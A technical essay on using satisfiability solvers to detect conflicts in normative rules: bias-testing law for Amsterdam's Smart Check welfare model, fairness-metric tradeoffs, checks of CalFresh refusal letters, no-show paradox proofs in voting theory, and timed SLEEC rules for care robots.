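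The duty to test has been postponed. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for many high-risk systems now start in 2027 or 2028. So in December 2026 the permission is in force, but the AI Act's duty to examine these systems for bias does not yet apply to them. The general ban on discrimination already binds cities, but it forbids an outcome without prescribing a test. A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself, was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

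For the solver, the exception replaces the first formula. Let *N* mean that no other data would do and *S* that the provider meets the other five conditions:

1. if *D* then (*N* and *S*)
2. *T*
3. if *T* then *D*

The solver can now make all four letters true. From this solution, the city can see what it must arrange before it may test. If *N* is false because synthetic data would be good enough, testing does not require sensitive data, the third formula no longer applies, and the city needs no exception.

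The conditions stay consistent only if the city adds no requirement that conflicts with them. Suppose it also promises that outside journalists may check the individual records. The fourth condition bars sharing those records with other parties, so the conflict returns with a larger core. Lighthouse faced a similar obstacle because the GDPR prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign of tampering but could not rule it out, and the city failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data.

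The fifth condition could cause problems for a program like Smart Check. Its developers believed they had corrected the bias, but it reappeared in another form a few months later. A provider that deletes the sensitive data after a correction has to collect new data, and justify doing so again, to detect bias that returns.

*T* also leaves open which fairness measure to use. The AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics" appropriate to the system's purpose, but the provision does not name a fairness measure, and the four in Amsterdam's table gave different results. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists often find it unclear how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. A court could still find discrimination even if a city satisfied all three formulas and passed its chosen test.

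### Equal burdens or equal treatment of equal scores

Amsterdam applied one cutoff to everyone. Giving each group its own cutoff would equalise false positive shares more directly, but it would conflict with another plausible rule, that two people with the same score should get the same decision.

Take two invented groups of 100 applicants. The scores are calibrated within both groups.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: not needing investigation | Group B: applicants | Group B: not needing investigation |
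|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 12 | 35 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 40 | 32 |

With Smart Check's cutoff of 0.56, the program flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8. It wrongly flags 20 people in group A (12 + 8) and 8 in group B (6 + 2). Raising the cutoff to 0.7 for group A alone leaves 8 wrong flags in each group, as the city wanted. But the 15 people in group B who score 0.6 then face an investigation, while the 30 people in group A with the same score do not.

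No shared cutoff avoids this unless it flags nobody. A cutoff between 0.6 and 0.8 gives 8 wrong flags in one group and 2 in the other, one between 0.2 and 0.4 gives 32 and 29, and flagging everyone gives 40 and 61. Given these scores, the core consists of equal false positive shares, one cutoff for all, and the requirement to flag somebody. The conflict is statistical because it depends on how the scores are spread in the two groups.

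Separate cutoffs also change the false discovery rates, from 29% and 32% with the shared cutoff to 20% and 32%. Lighthouse notes that unequal false discovery rates could count as a violation of equal treatment, because a flag no longer means the same for everyone. Someone who shares Hedden's view that only calibration is plausibly required would keep the shared cutoff and accept the gap between 20 and 8, but someone concerned first with the people visited at home for no reason might prefer separate cutoffs.

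Reweighting may not escape the dilemma, even though the program still applies one cutoff and never receives anyone's nationality, because it changes the scores. If it lowers the scores of non-Western applicants relative to their true risk, a score of 0.6 represents a different level of risk in each group, and the unequal treatment is in the scores instead of the cutoff.

The two methods also differ legally. Reweighting uses group membership during development, while separate cutoffs require each applicant's group as an input for every decision as long as the program runs. Where the groups are ethnic, separate cutoffs are hard to reconcile with an exception that requires deleting the data once the bias is corrected.

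### Removing group information altogether

Leaving the nationality column out of Amsterdam's model did not remove every trace of applicants' groups. The remaining 15 inputs still led the model to wrongly flag non-Western applicants far more often. Researchers have tried a stronger method, training a model so that nobody could recover a person's group from its representation. The representation is the internal summary of each person that the model uses to make its prediction.

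*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of invariance. Marginal invariance requires the representations to have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome. Because the score depends only on the representation, marginal invariance guarantees independence and class-conditional invariance guarantees separation. When base rates differ, marginal invariance therefore rules out separation, sufficiency and calibration within groups, while class-conditional invariance rules out independence, sufficiency and calibration, apart from the usual exceptions for useless or perfect scores.

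The incompatibilities are familiar from the COMPAS debate. Parikh and colleagues add that a developer who removes group information thereby chooses one of the fairness criteria, perhaps without noticing. Removing all group information from Smart Check would have imposed equal flagging rates, which was not the target the city had picked.

Flagging the same share *q* of both groups also makes the program less accurate. Its error rate in a group with base rate *p* is at least the difference between *q* and *p*, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For Amsterdam's base rates of 47% and 60%, that minimum is about 13 percentage points, and all of it could fall on one group.

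Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In some runs, they removed positive cases from one group to widen the difference in base rates. Most methods for hiding group membership failed, so the researchers used one that came close. The table gives their results for Adult and Dutch, a census dataset. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

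| | Ranking accuracy | Gap in flagging rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary model | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Dutch, ordinary model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

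On the Dutch data, the ordinary model's error rates were already nearly equal, and removing group information created a gap of 31 points. Class-conditional invariance did better on both datasets, but on Communities and Crime, another of the five datasets, it widened the gap in error rates from 0.20 to 0.28.

Parikh and colleagues also prove that if base rates change but the features of people with the same outcome in the same group keep the same distribution, class-conditional invariance still holds and marginal invariance generally does not. Under that condition, equal error rates in old records are more likely to hold for live applications than equal flagging rates. Amsterdam's false positive share also depends on the base rates, so shares that are equal across groups in the old records may not stay equal.

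Class-conditional invariance can hide important differences between cases with the same label. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. To make the patients' representations match across groups, the model has to treat a severe case in one group like a milder case in the other. In welfare, the label "investigation-worthy" may cover both serious concealment of assets and trivial paperwork errors. If the proportions of these differed between groups, the model could similarly treat serious concealment in one group like a paperwork error in the other.

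### Checking the reasons given to applicants

Group statistics are of little use to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. Smart Check's design let staff see which data had raised a score, but explaining a score does not provide a legal ground for a decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a solver to check whether the explanations that agencies give applicants are valid under the governing law.

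Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla studied CalFresh, California's food assistance program. A language model translated the state's eligibility regulations into formulas. The researchers took 50 disputed cases from published appeal decisions, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. For each case, they reconstructed the agency's explanation, its decision and the facts. An SMT solver then tested whether the law and the explanation could both be true.

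Suppose the income limit for a household is $2,000 a month, and a letter refuses benefits to a household with $1,500 because its income is too high. The formulas are:

- a refusal for excess income requires an income above 2,000 (the law)
- the agency refuses for excess income (the letter)
- income = 1,500 (the letter)

They are unsatisfiable, and the core can be traced to the income clause, which the applicant can cite on appeal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the method found violations in explanations that seem reasonable to a human reader.

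An unsatisfiable result means that the stated reason does not justify the decision. The refusal may still be correct, since the household might live outside California and be ineligible for that reason. The result can also come from a mistake in the language model's translation of the law, so somebody has to read the clauses in the core before relying on the result.

The solver can return "satisfiable" even if the letter omits important facts or states false ones. For example, if the letter mentions excess income but gives no figure, the solver can assign an income of $3,000, unless the encoding requires the agency to state the amount.

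Unlike the core for data protection and bias testing, this one shows a fault in the letter, not the law, because the agency could have written a valid letter. To look for conflicts within the CalFresh regulations, one would remove the letters and have the solver search for a household whose circumstances require the agency to both grant and refuse benefits.

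## Voting rules: finding the number of voters at which two principles clash

The solver in the CalFresh study tested one letter at a time. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, researchers use solvers to test every possible voting rule at once. A voting rule is an algorithm that takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner. The voters may be citizens, committee members or software agents choosing a joint plan. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) proposes building ethical principles into group decision systems as constraints, some of which are absolute and some of which can be overridden if the consequences are good enough.

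Suppose the shelter's staff vote on four sites for a second building, A, B, C and D. Two principles seem reasonable:

- the Condorcet principle: if one site beats each of the others in a one-to-one majority comparison, it wins;
- participation: no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home.

A candidate who beats all the others is called a Condorcet winner. There may not be one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Condorcet principle then leaves the choice open.

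Finding a violation of participation requires comparing an election's actual result with the result of a recount that leaves out one of the ballots. Fishburn and Brams found such violations in the single transferable vote, a widely used rule, and called them the no-show paradox. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, then proved that no rule can satisfy both Condorcet's principle and participation once there are at least four candidates and 25 voters.

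### Why the principles clash

The proof depends on the lemma that X cannot win if Y beats X by more votes than anyone beats Y. Suppose D beats B by 7 votes and nobody beats D by more than 5. Suppose also that B wins, and that six more voters then join who rank B first and D second. By participation, B must still win, since otherwise one of the six would have done better by not voting. But D now beats B by one vote and also beats everyone else, so D is the Condorcet winner and must win instead of B.

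In an example with 15 voters, three rank the sites ADBC (A first, C last), three ADCB, five DBCA and four BCAD. The table shows the winner and margin of each one-to-one contest before and after four more voters, all with the ranking CABD, join.

| Contest | 15 voters | 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B by 3 | A by 1 |
| A and C | C by 3 | C by 7 |
| A and D | A by 5 | A by 9 |
| B and C | B by 9 | B by 5 |
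| B and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |
| C and D | D by 7 | D by 3 |

1. With 15 voters, the lemma excludes D (A beats D by 5, and nobody beats A by more than 3). It excludes B because of D, and C because of B. So A wins.
2. With 19 voters, the lemma excludes A (C beats A by 7, and nobody beats C by more than 5). It also excludes C because of B. So B or D wins.
3. The four new voters prefer A to both B and D. At least one of them would have done better by staying at home.

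The largest election in the argument has 25 voters, the 19 in the table plus the six needed for the lemma to exclude A. The proof gives no reason to think that 25 is the smallest possible number, and a master's thesis later reduced it to 21.

### Writing the question as clauses

*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) shows that with four candidates, a voting rule can satisfy both principles for up to 11 voters, but not for 12.

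They started from a straightforward encoding. A profile is a complete set of ballots. For each profile and each candidate, there is one yes-or-no variable, which is true if that candidate wins at that profile. The clauses are:

- at every profile, at least one candidate wins, and no two candidates both win;
- at every profile with a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins and the others do not;
- if X wins at a profile and one more voter joins, then either X or someone the new voter prefers to X wins at the new profile.

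A solution to these formulas is a complete voting rule, with a winner for every profile. If the formulas have no solution, no such rule exists.

The number of possible profiles makes the problem difficult. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so 12 voters can produce 24¹², or about 37 quadrillion, profiles. Brandt and colleagues therefore began with rules that depend only on the six margins between pairs of candidates. Many profiles share the same margins, and up to 11 voters can produce only 1,204,215 different lists of margins. Even so, the formula for 15 voters had 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses, and solving it took 50 minutes.

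For 11 voters, the solver found a rule that uses only margins and satisfies both principles, so the principles are compatible for 11 voters. For 12 voters, it found that no such rule exists, but a rule that used more information from the ballots might still have satisfied both.

To close this gap, Brandt and colleagues examined the proof behind the negative answer, which used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings and had the same four ballots in every profile. They wrote a new formula that covered only profiles of this form but allowed any voting rule, and it was also unsatisfiable. Leaving out the other profiles is safe because a rule that satisfied both principles on every profile would also satisfy them on these.

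### A core small enough to read

To explain why a formula was unsatisfiable, Brandt and colleagues extracted minimal unsatisfiable cores. They first looked for a small set of profiles whose clauses already conflict, then for a minimal core within those clauses. This two-step search often reduced the cores to a tenth of the size.

A simpler theorem of theirs, whose core fits on a page, concerns maximin, a voting rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Maximin therefore elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Suppose six voters cast the ballots ABDC, BDCA (twice), CABD (twice) and DCAB. B and C tie for the smallest worst defeat, at 4–2 each, while A and D each lose one contest 5–1.

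Suppose a seventh voter joins with the ballot ABCD. A loses to C by 5–2, B loses to A by 5–2, and D loses to B by 6–1. C's worst defeat is only 4–3, so C wins. If the new ballot is DCBA instead, B wins, because swapping A with D and B with C turns ABCD into DCBA and leaves the original six ballots unchanged.

A core for this example has nine clauses:

- one clause stating that A, B, C or D wins among the six;
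- two participation clauses for ABCD: if A wins among the six, then A wins among the seven, and if B wins among the six, then A or B wins among the seven;
- two maximin clauses stating that neither A nor B wins once ABCD has joined;
- the four mirror-image clauses for DCBA, about D and C.

One of the four candidates must win when only the six voters take part. If A or B wins, adding a voter with the ballot ABCD makes C win, so that voter would have done better by not voting. If C or D wins, a voter with the ballot DCBA would likewise have done better by not voting. Therefore, no tie-breaking rule can prevent this problem under maximin once there are seven voters.

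Brandt and colleagues represent such cores as diagrams. Each profile is a node, a clause about a single profile labels its node, and a participation clause is an arrow between two nodes. A program drew the diagrams, which made it easy to see whether a core was worth translating.

### Checking the 12-voter proof

The proof of the main theorem takes a few more steps and also uses participation in reverse. If a voter leaves, the winner must stay the same or change to someone that voter likes less, since otherwise the voter would have been better off leaving. So a voter who ranks the winner last can leave without changing the result.

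The argument starts with ten voters: two have the ballot ABDC, three have BDCA, three have CABD and two have DCAB. The same swap of A with D and B with C leaves this profile unchanged, so it is enough to consider the case in which A or B wins.

1. Two ABCD voters join, making 12. A or B must still win.
2. Suppose A wins. Two BDCA voters leave and one ACDB voter joins, and A must still win. But C now beats each of the others 6–5. So B, not A, wins among the 12.
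3. One DCAB voter leaves, and B still wins. Two CABD voters leave, and the winner must be B or D. Nine voters remain.
4. Suppose B wins among the nine. Two BADC voters join, and B must still win. But A now beats B and C by 6–5 and D by 7–4.
5. Suppose D wins among the nine. One ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join, and D must still win. But B now beats A and C by 6–5 and D by 7–4.

Every case ends in a contradiction. The version in Brandt and colleagues' conference paper has a small error in step 4. It adds only one BADC voter, which leaves A and C tied at 5–5, so A is not yet a Condorcet winner. Adding a second BADC voter fixes this, and the bound of 12 still holds because the election then has only 11 voters.

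The positive half of the result is a table that lists a winner for each of the 1,204,215 lists of margins. Anyone can check it mechanically against the two principles. The rule it defines also never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. The rule picks one of maximin's winners in 99.8% of the cases, but nobody has found a short description of it. A committee of 11 could use this rule without breaking either principle, though it would be hard to explain to the supporters of a losing site why their site lost.

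### From 12 voters to any number

A solver can only check finite cases. To get from these to a general theorem, researchers show that any rule for a larger election can be turned into one for a smaller election with the same properties. So if no such rule exists for the smaller election, none exists for the larger one.

For the no-show theorem, both parts of this argument are easy. Extra candidates can go at the bottom of every ballot, where they can never win. With one voter, the Condorcet principle elects that voter's favourite. If adding another voter made a bottom candidate win, that voter would have done better by not voting, which the participation principle forbids. Extra voters don't remove the conflict either, because any rule that satisfies both principles in all elections of up to 100 voters must also satisfy them in elections of 12.

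The contradiction found in small elections is also relevant to a city where 10,000 people always vote. An ABCD ballot and a DCBA ballot cancel out in every one-to-one contest, so adding 4,994 such pairs to every profile in the proof changes none of the margins. The same contradiction therefore arises in elections of between 9,996 and 10,000 voters.

Tang and Lin introduced this method in 2008, using Arrow's theorem, which concerns voting rules that rank all the candidates. With three or more candidates, no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two, and prevent any single voter from always deciding the result. The small case has two voters and three candidates. That gives 36 profiles with six possible results each, so there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, rules. A solver shows in under a second that none of them meets all three conditions.

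Going from the small case to the general theorem was harder. One way to shrink an election by one voter is to have two voters always cast the same ballot and count them as one person. But if those two together always decide the result, the smaller rule has a dictator even though the larger one did not. The proof must shrink the election in a way that avoids this. Chatterjee and Sen (2014) review this work and a later paper by Geist and Endriss, and describe both as reducing a problem of any size to a small base case for the computer.

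The step to more voters can also fail. In *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters use a solver to prove that with three voters and three candidates, no rule is strategyproof and also elects any candidate whom a majority ranks first. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking. The formula has 12,048 clauses, of which only nine are in the core. Geist and Peters can extend the result to more candidates but know no direct way to extend it to more voters. Duplicating a voter doesn't work, because two voters are a majority of three but not of four. The theorem does hold for larger elections, but that follows from the older Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In other settings, the step may be false, for example if the conflict arises only with an odd number of voters.

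### Searching for conflicts automatically

Once one induction step covers many principles, a computer can look for conflicts without anyone suggesting them. Geist and Endriss did this in 2011 for a related problem, how to extend a ranking of single items to a ranking of sets. An example is whether somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer the set {A, C} to {B}. They wrote 20 principles for such rankings in a formal language and proved that any conflict between principles of a certain form carries over from small cases to larger ones. A solver then tested the combinations and found 84 minimal conflicts, several of them previously unknown. This is close to what a city would want for its rulebook, but it worked because all 20 principles had that form. For more complicated problems, according to Geist and Peters, people usually still have to come up with the conjectures themselves.

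Rules that use chance need a different solver because probabilities can take infinitely many values. Brandl, Brandt and Geist used an SMT solver to prove that efficiency and strategyproofness conflict for such rules. The conflict holds for at least four voters and at least four candidates if voters may rank candidates as equal and the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Geist (2016), in *Generating Insights in Social Choice Theory via Computer-aided Methods*, says this result generalises several existing theorems.

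Both principles require a way to compare lotteries. A voter counts one lottery as at least as good as another if, for every candidate X, it gives at least as high a chance of electing someone the voter likes at least as much as X. For a voter who ranks the candidates ABC, a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C is better than an equal chance of all three. A rule is inefficient if it can pick a lottery when another would be at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. It is open to manipulation if a voter can get a better lottery by submitting a false ranking.

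The solver could not handle all of the million or so profiles, so the researchers started from one at which a well-known method, random serial dictatorship, gives an inefficient result. In that method, voters take turns in random order to narrow down the candidates to their favourites. The researchers kept only the 10,000 or so profiles reachable from that starting profile through up to four successive false ballots, and these were enough to produce a contradiction.

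Manuel Eberl then verified the result in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof. This guards against mistakes in the script that writes the clauses, which a solver cannot catch. A person still has to read the Isabelle definitions and confirm that they match the intended meanings of "efficient" and "strategyproof".

### Recent results

In a 2022 lecture, Moulin asked about another pair of principles, reinforcement and the Condorcet principle. Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups of voters both elect X, they also elect X when they vote together. Young and Levenglick had proved, using 13 voters, that the two principles conflict. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) uses a SAT solver to show that, for three candidates, the conflict begins at eight voters. A version of maximin avoids it for up to seven. The paper also repeats the bound of 12 voters for the no-show theorem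 and states that no proof with fewer voters exists, but this is established only for four candidates. With five candidates, there are 120 possible rankings, and Brandt and colleagues could not determine whether the conflict begins with fewer than 12 voters.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that return a complete ranking, treat all voters alike and respect unanimity. Solvers proved in less than a minute that none of these rules is strategyproof with five candidates and two voters, or with four candidates and four voters. The first case has 14,400 profiles and 120 possible results for each, so it needs about 1.7 million variables.

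SAT solvers scale poorly to large numbers of voters, as *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) notes. The paper instead uses mixed-integer linear programming, which works with whole numbers and fractions rather than one variable for each profile and result. It studies committees elected by approval votes and asks when there is a committee that no group of voters would want to replace, using only the share of seats their numbers entitle them to. Whether such a committee always exists was a well-known open problem when the paper appeared.

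### Is participation too much to ask?

Participation may be too strong an axiom to be an ethical requirement. It must hold in every possible election, however unlikely, and a voter would need to know nearly everyone else's ballot to profit from staying at home. A rule doesn't obviously wrong voters if its only fault is a loophole that nobody could find in time. Hedden made a similar objection to most of the criteria in the COMPAS debate. Brandt and colleagues disagree, and call participation evidently desirable wherever voting is voluntary. They acknowledge that the Condorcet principle has critics.

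The core is useful in this dispute because it shows exactly where the proof relies on each principle. In the 12-voter proof, every Condorcet winner wins at least two contests by only 6–5. Somebody who cares less about such narrow majorities could apply the Condorcet principle only to candidates who win by more. That would invalidate this proof but not necessarily the theorem. Another core may remain, so the solver has to run again after any change to the principles. Holzman proved that the clash persists under a weaker form of the Condorcet principle, and Sanver and Zwicker proved the same for a weaker form of participation.

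Allowing ties also weakens the requirements, but helps only a little. The two principles are compatible for up to 16 voters if voters judge a tie by the best candidate in it, and for up to 13 if they judge it by the worst. An earlier impossibility proof for the worst-candidate case required 971 voters.

The proof with 15 and 19 voters suggests another way to resolve the clash, which is to weaken participation. The lemma applies participation only to voters who rank the winner first. The only step that applies it to other voters is the one where four CABD voters join, since A is their second choice. A weaker principle, positive involvement, requires only that if X wins, adding a voter who ranks X first cannot make X lose. Maximin satisfies both positive involvement and the Condorcet principle for any number of voters.

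Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, shows that the conflict returns if two more principles join the list. One is that a candidate who loses to each of the others never wins. The other, resolvability, is that one additional voter can always turn any of the tied winners into the sole winner. Holliday's proof uses five candidates and elections of up to about 260 voters. He leaves the case of exactly four candidates open. No three of the four principles conflict, as existing voting rules demonstrate:

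| Principle given up | A rule that keeps the other three |
|---|---|
| A candidate who beats all others wins | Borda count, which gives points for each place on a ballot |
| A candidate who loses to all others never wins | Maximin |
| Positive involvement | Ranked Pairs, which gives priority to the largest majorities |
| Resolvability | Split Cycle, which disregards the weakest majority in each cycle |

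If a committee finds participation too demanding, the table shows what it would still give up by adopting the weaker version. Under maximin, for instance, the staff could end up with a site that loses to every alternative.

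## Care robots: checking timed rules with a satisfiability solver

A solver can represent an election as a list of ballots because an election happens all at once, but a care robot works all day. Its rules contain deadlines, exceptions and fallbacks, and whether it can keep a rule may depend on something that happened ten minutes earlier.

Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto, among others, have developed a language for such rules and two tools that check them for conflicts. They call the rules SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The first tool, SLEECVAL, compares the rules in pairs. The later one, LEGOS-SLEEC, gives the whole set to a satisfiability solver.

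### The rule language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe the language, which they designed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A rule refers to events and measures. An event happens at one moment, such as a fall or a request. A measure is information that the robot can read whenever it needs to, such as the room temperature or whether the user is undressed. The language has five main keywords:

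- "when" introduces the event that triggers the rule, sometimes with a condition on the measures;
- "then" introduces the response, an event that must happen or must not happen;
- "within" sets the deadline for a response, or the length of a ban;
- "otherwise" gives a fallback if the deadline passes;
- "unless" introduces an exception, which cancels the response and may put another in its place.

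One rule for a robot that helps people dress requires it to open the curtains within 60 seconds when the user asks. If the user is underdressed, the robot must refuse within 30 seconds. If the user is highly distressed, it must open them after all. When both exceptions apply, the later one takes precedence, so the robot opens the curtains.

An exception can also have no response of its own, and then the rule requires nothing when that exception applies. Another rule requires the same robot to call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user does not agree to support calls, unless there is an emergency. The last exception has no response, so in an emergency the rule doesn't require a call at all, even for a user who wants one. Most readers would instead take the rule to mean that an emergency overrides the user's refusal. The curtain rule avoids this problem by repeating the response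 after its last exception.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to earlier work that read "unless" as "or", because a rule with two exceptions then has two non-equivalent translations. LEGOS-SLEEC removes exceptions before it checks the rules. The curtain rule becomes three simpler rules, one for users who are neither underdressed nor highly distressed, one for users who are underdressed but not highly distressed, and one for any highly distressed user.

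### An inevitable conflict

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain the method behind LEGOS-SLEEC with two simpler curtain rules:

- when the user asks for open curtains and is not underdressed, the robot opens them within 30 minutes;
- when the user asks for open curtains, the robot does not open them for 40 minutes.

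Any request from a dressed user now forces the robot to break a rule, so the first rule is in inevitable conflict. The second rule is not, because the robot can follow it when an underdressed user asks. Checking only whether the rules are consistent would miss this problem, as it would with the shelter's guest list.

The remedy is to add the fact that a dressed user makes a request. Feng and colleagues then run what they call an emptiness test, which checks whether the rules allow any trace (a timed record of events and measures) containing such a request. If no such trace exists, the rule is in inevitable conflict.

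An ordinary satisfiability solver needs a fixed list of variables, but nobody knows in advance how many requests a user will make. Feng and colleagues therefore translate the rules into a form of first-order logic, which can express "for every request" and "there is an opening". Each occurrence of an event becomes an object with a time attached. The measures at each moment become attributes of another object, and an extra axiom prevents the solver from giving one moment two different sets of readings. With times in minutes, the formulas are:

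- for every request at a time *t* when the user is not underdressed, there is an opening at some time *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 30;
- for every request at a time *t*, there is no opening at any time *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 40;
- there is a request at some time when the user is not underdressed.

The solver can derive a contradiction in four steps:

1. The third formula provides a request. Call its time *t*₀.
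2. By the first formula, there is an opening at some time *u*₀ between *t*₀ and *t*₀ + 30.
3. By the second formula, there is no opening between *t*₀ and *t*₀ + 40.
4. Since *u*₀ lies in both intervals, the formulas contradict each other.

The argument uses nothing about the rest of the day, so it covers every possible trace, however many requests the user makes.

### Four problems, one test

The same test finds three other defects, depending on which rules and which fact the solver receives.

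| Problem | Rules | Added fact | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitable conflict | All | The rule's trigger occurs | Unsatisfiable |
| Redundancy | All except the rule in question | The robot breaks that rule | Unsatisfiable |
| Excessive restriction | All | A desired behaviour occurs | Unsatisfiable |
| Insufficiency | All | An unwanted behaviour occurs | Satisfiable |

A rule is redundant if the others already guarantee it. Suppose the robot must give a signal as soon as a dressed user asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Another rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. If the limit after the signal were 40 minutes, the 30-minute rule would matter. Redundancy does no harm at first, but someone may later change one rule and forget the other.

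A set of rules is too restrictive if it prevents the robot from doing something it is meant to do. In Feng and colleagues' example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. These rules are compatible with each other, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never fulfill its purpose of staying with the user for half an hour.

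Insufficiency is the opposite defect, where the robot can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable. The rule about falls and emergencies may well be insufficient. A solver would find a trace that satisfies it even though a user falls in an emergency and the robot does not call support within a minute.

The last two tests depend on somebody writing down the purpose or the concern. The logic does not distinguish purposes from concerns. Feng and colleagues use the same fact, a dressed user asking for open curtains, as a privacy concern in one example and as desired behaviour in another.

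For an unsatisfiable result, the tool also highlights the words responsible. The solver records each step of its proof and the earlier steps it depends on. The tool traces the proof back from the contradiction and discards any steps that played no part. It then marks the triggers, conditions, responses and deadlines from which the remaining steps came. Suppose one rule requires a call within 10 minutes of any fall, and another requires a call within 20 minutes of a fall at night. The second rule is redundant, and the proof never uses the words "at night", so the tool leaves them unmarked. An unsatisfiable core would identify only the two rules.

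### A situational conflict

Feng and colleagues' second example involves two different triggers:

- after a support call, the robot opens the curtains within 40 minutes;
- after a request from a dressed user, it does not open them for 30 minutes.

The second rule is strange for a care robot, but it makes the timing easy to follow. Suppose the robot calls support at 10:00, so it has until 10:40 to open the curtains. At 10:10 they are still closed, and the user asks the robot to open them. The robot must then keep them closed until 10:40, which is all the time it had left. If the user had asked at 10:09, the ban would have ended at 10:39, leaving the robot one minute to open them.

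The robot could also have opened the curtains at 10:05, before the request, without breaking any rule. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a conflict can be situational even if the robot could have prevented it, as long as no rule has been broken by the time the conflict begins. A designer who receives a report of a situational conflict may therefore be able to fix it by changing the rules or by making the robot act sooner. The shelter could not have avoided its conflict by acting sooner, because the cold-night rule required it to fill its beds.

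Situational conflicts are harder for a solver to find. It has to look for a situation in which every possible continuation breaks a rule, and a plain satisfiability question asks only whether something exists. Feng and colleagues get round this by describing the state of each obligation:

- An obligation is active if a rule has imposed it and the robot has neither fulfilled nor violated it yet.
- It is forced if the robot has no usable fallback.
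- A duty to act is blocked if a forced ban on the same act lasts at least until the duty's deadline. A ban is blocked if a forced duty to perform the act falls due before the ban ends or at the same moment.

At 10:10, the duty to open the curtains and the ban on opening them are both active. Neither has a fallback, so both are forced, and each blocks the other. The solver can detect such a conflict by searching for a situation in which no rule has been broken so far, a rule has just taken effect, and its response is already blocked, which is an ordinary satisfiability question. The definitions of "forced" and "blocked" refer to each other, because a duty becomes forced when its fallback is blocked, so the solver expands them only as far as necessary.

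A fallback can remove the conflict. If the first rule ended with "otherwise phone the carer", the robot would not have to open the curtains. It could keep them closed until 10:40 and then phone.

The check is sound, meaning that every situational conflict it reports follows from the rules. But it misses conflicts in which the obligation that causes the trouble does not exist yet, which Feng and colleagues call transitive. The following rules have the same structure as their four-rule example, with different timings, because their starting situation already breaks one of the rules:

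- after a curtain request, the robot opens the curtains within 5 minutes;
- after giving eye drops, it keeps the curtains closed for 4 minutes;
- after a medication reminder, it gives eye drops within 3 minutes;
- after a curtain request, it gives no eye drops for 1 minute.

Suppose the robot gives eye drops at 12:00, and a curtain request and a medication reminder both arrive at 12:01. The robot must give the next drops after 12:02 and no later than 12:04. Whichever time it chooses, it must then keep the curtains closed until after 12:06. But it must also open them after 12:04 and no later than 12:06. At 12:01 the robot is therefore certain to break a rule, but the check finds nothing blocked because no ban in force at that moment lasts until 12:06.

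The check would still report a conflict for a later situation, such as when the robot gives the second dose at 12:03. The designer would learn that the curtain rule and the eye-drop rule clash, but not that it was already too late at 12:01.

### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

The rules for ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home, contain a more realistic conflict. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give two rules about emergencies:

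- when the smoke alarm goes off, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes;
- when somebody is on the floor, it calls emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it does not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose somebody falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 but may not call until after 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

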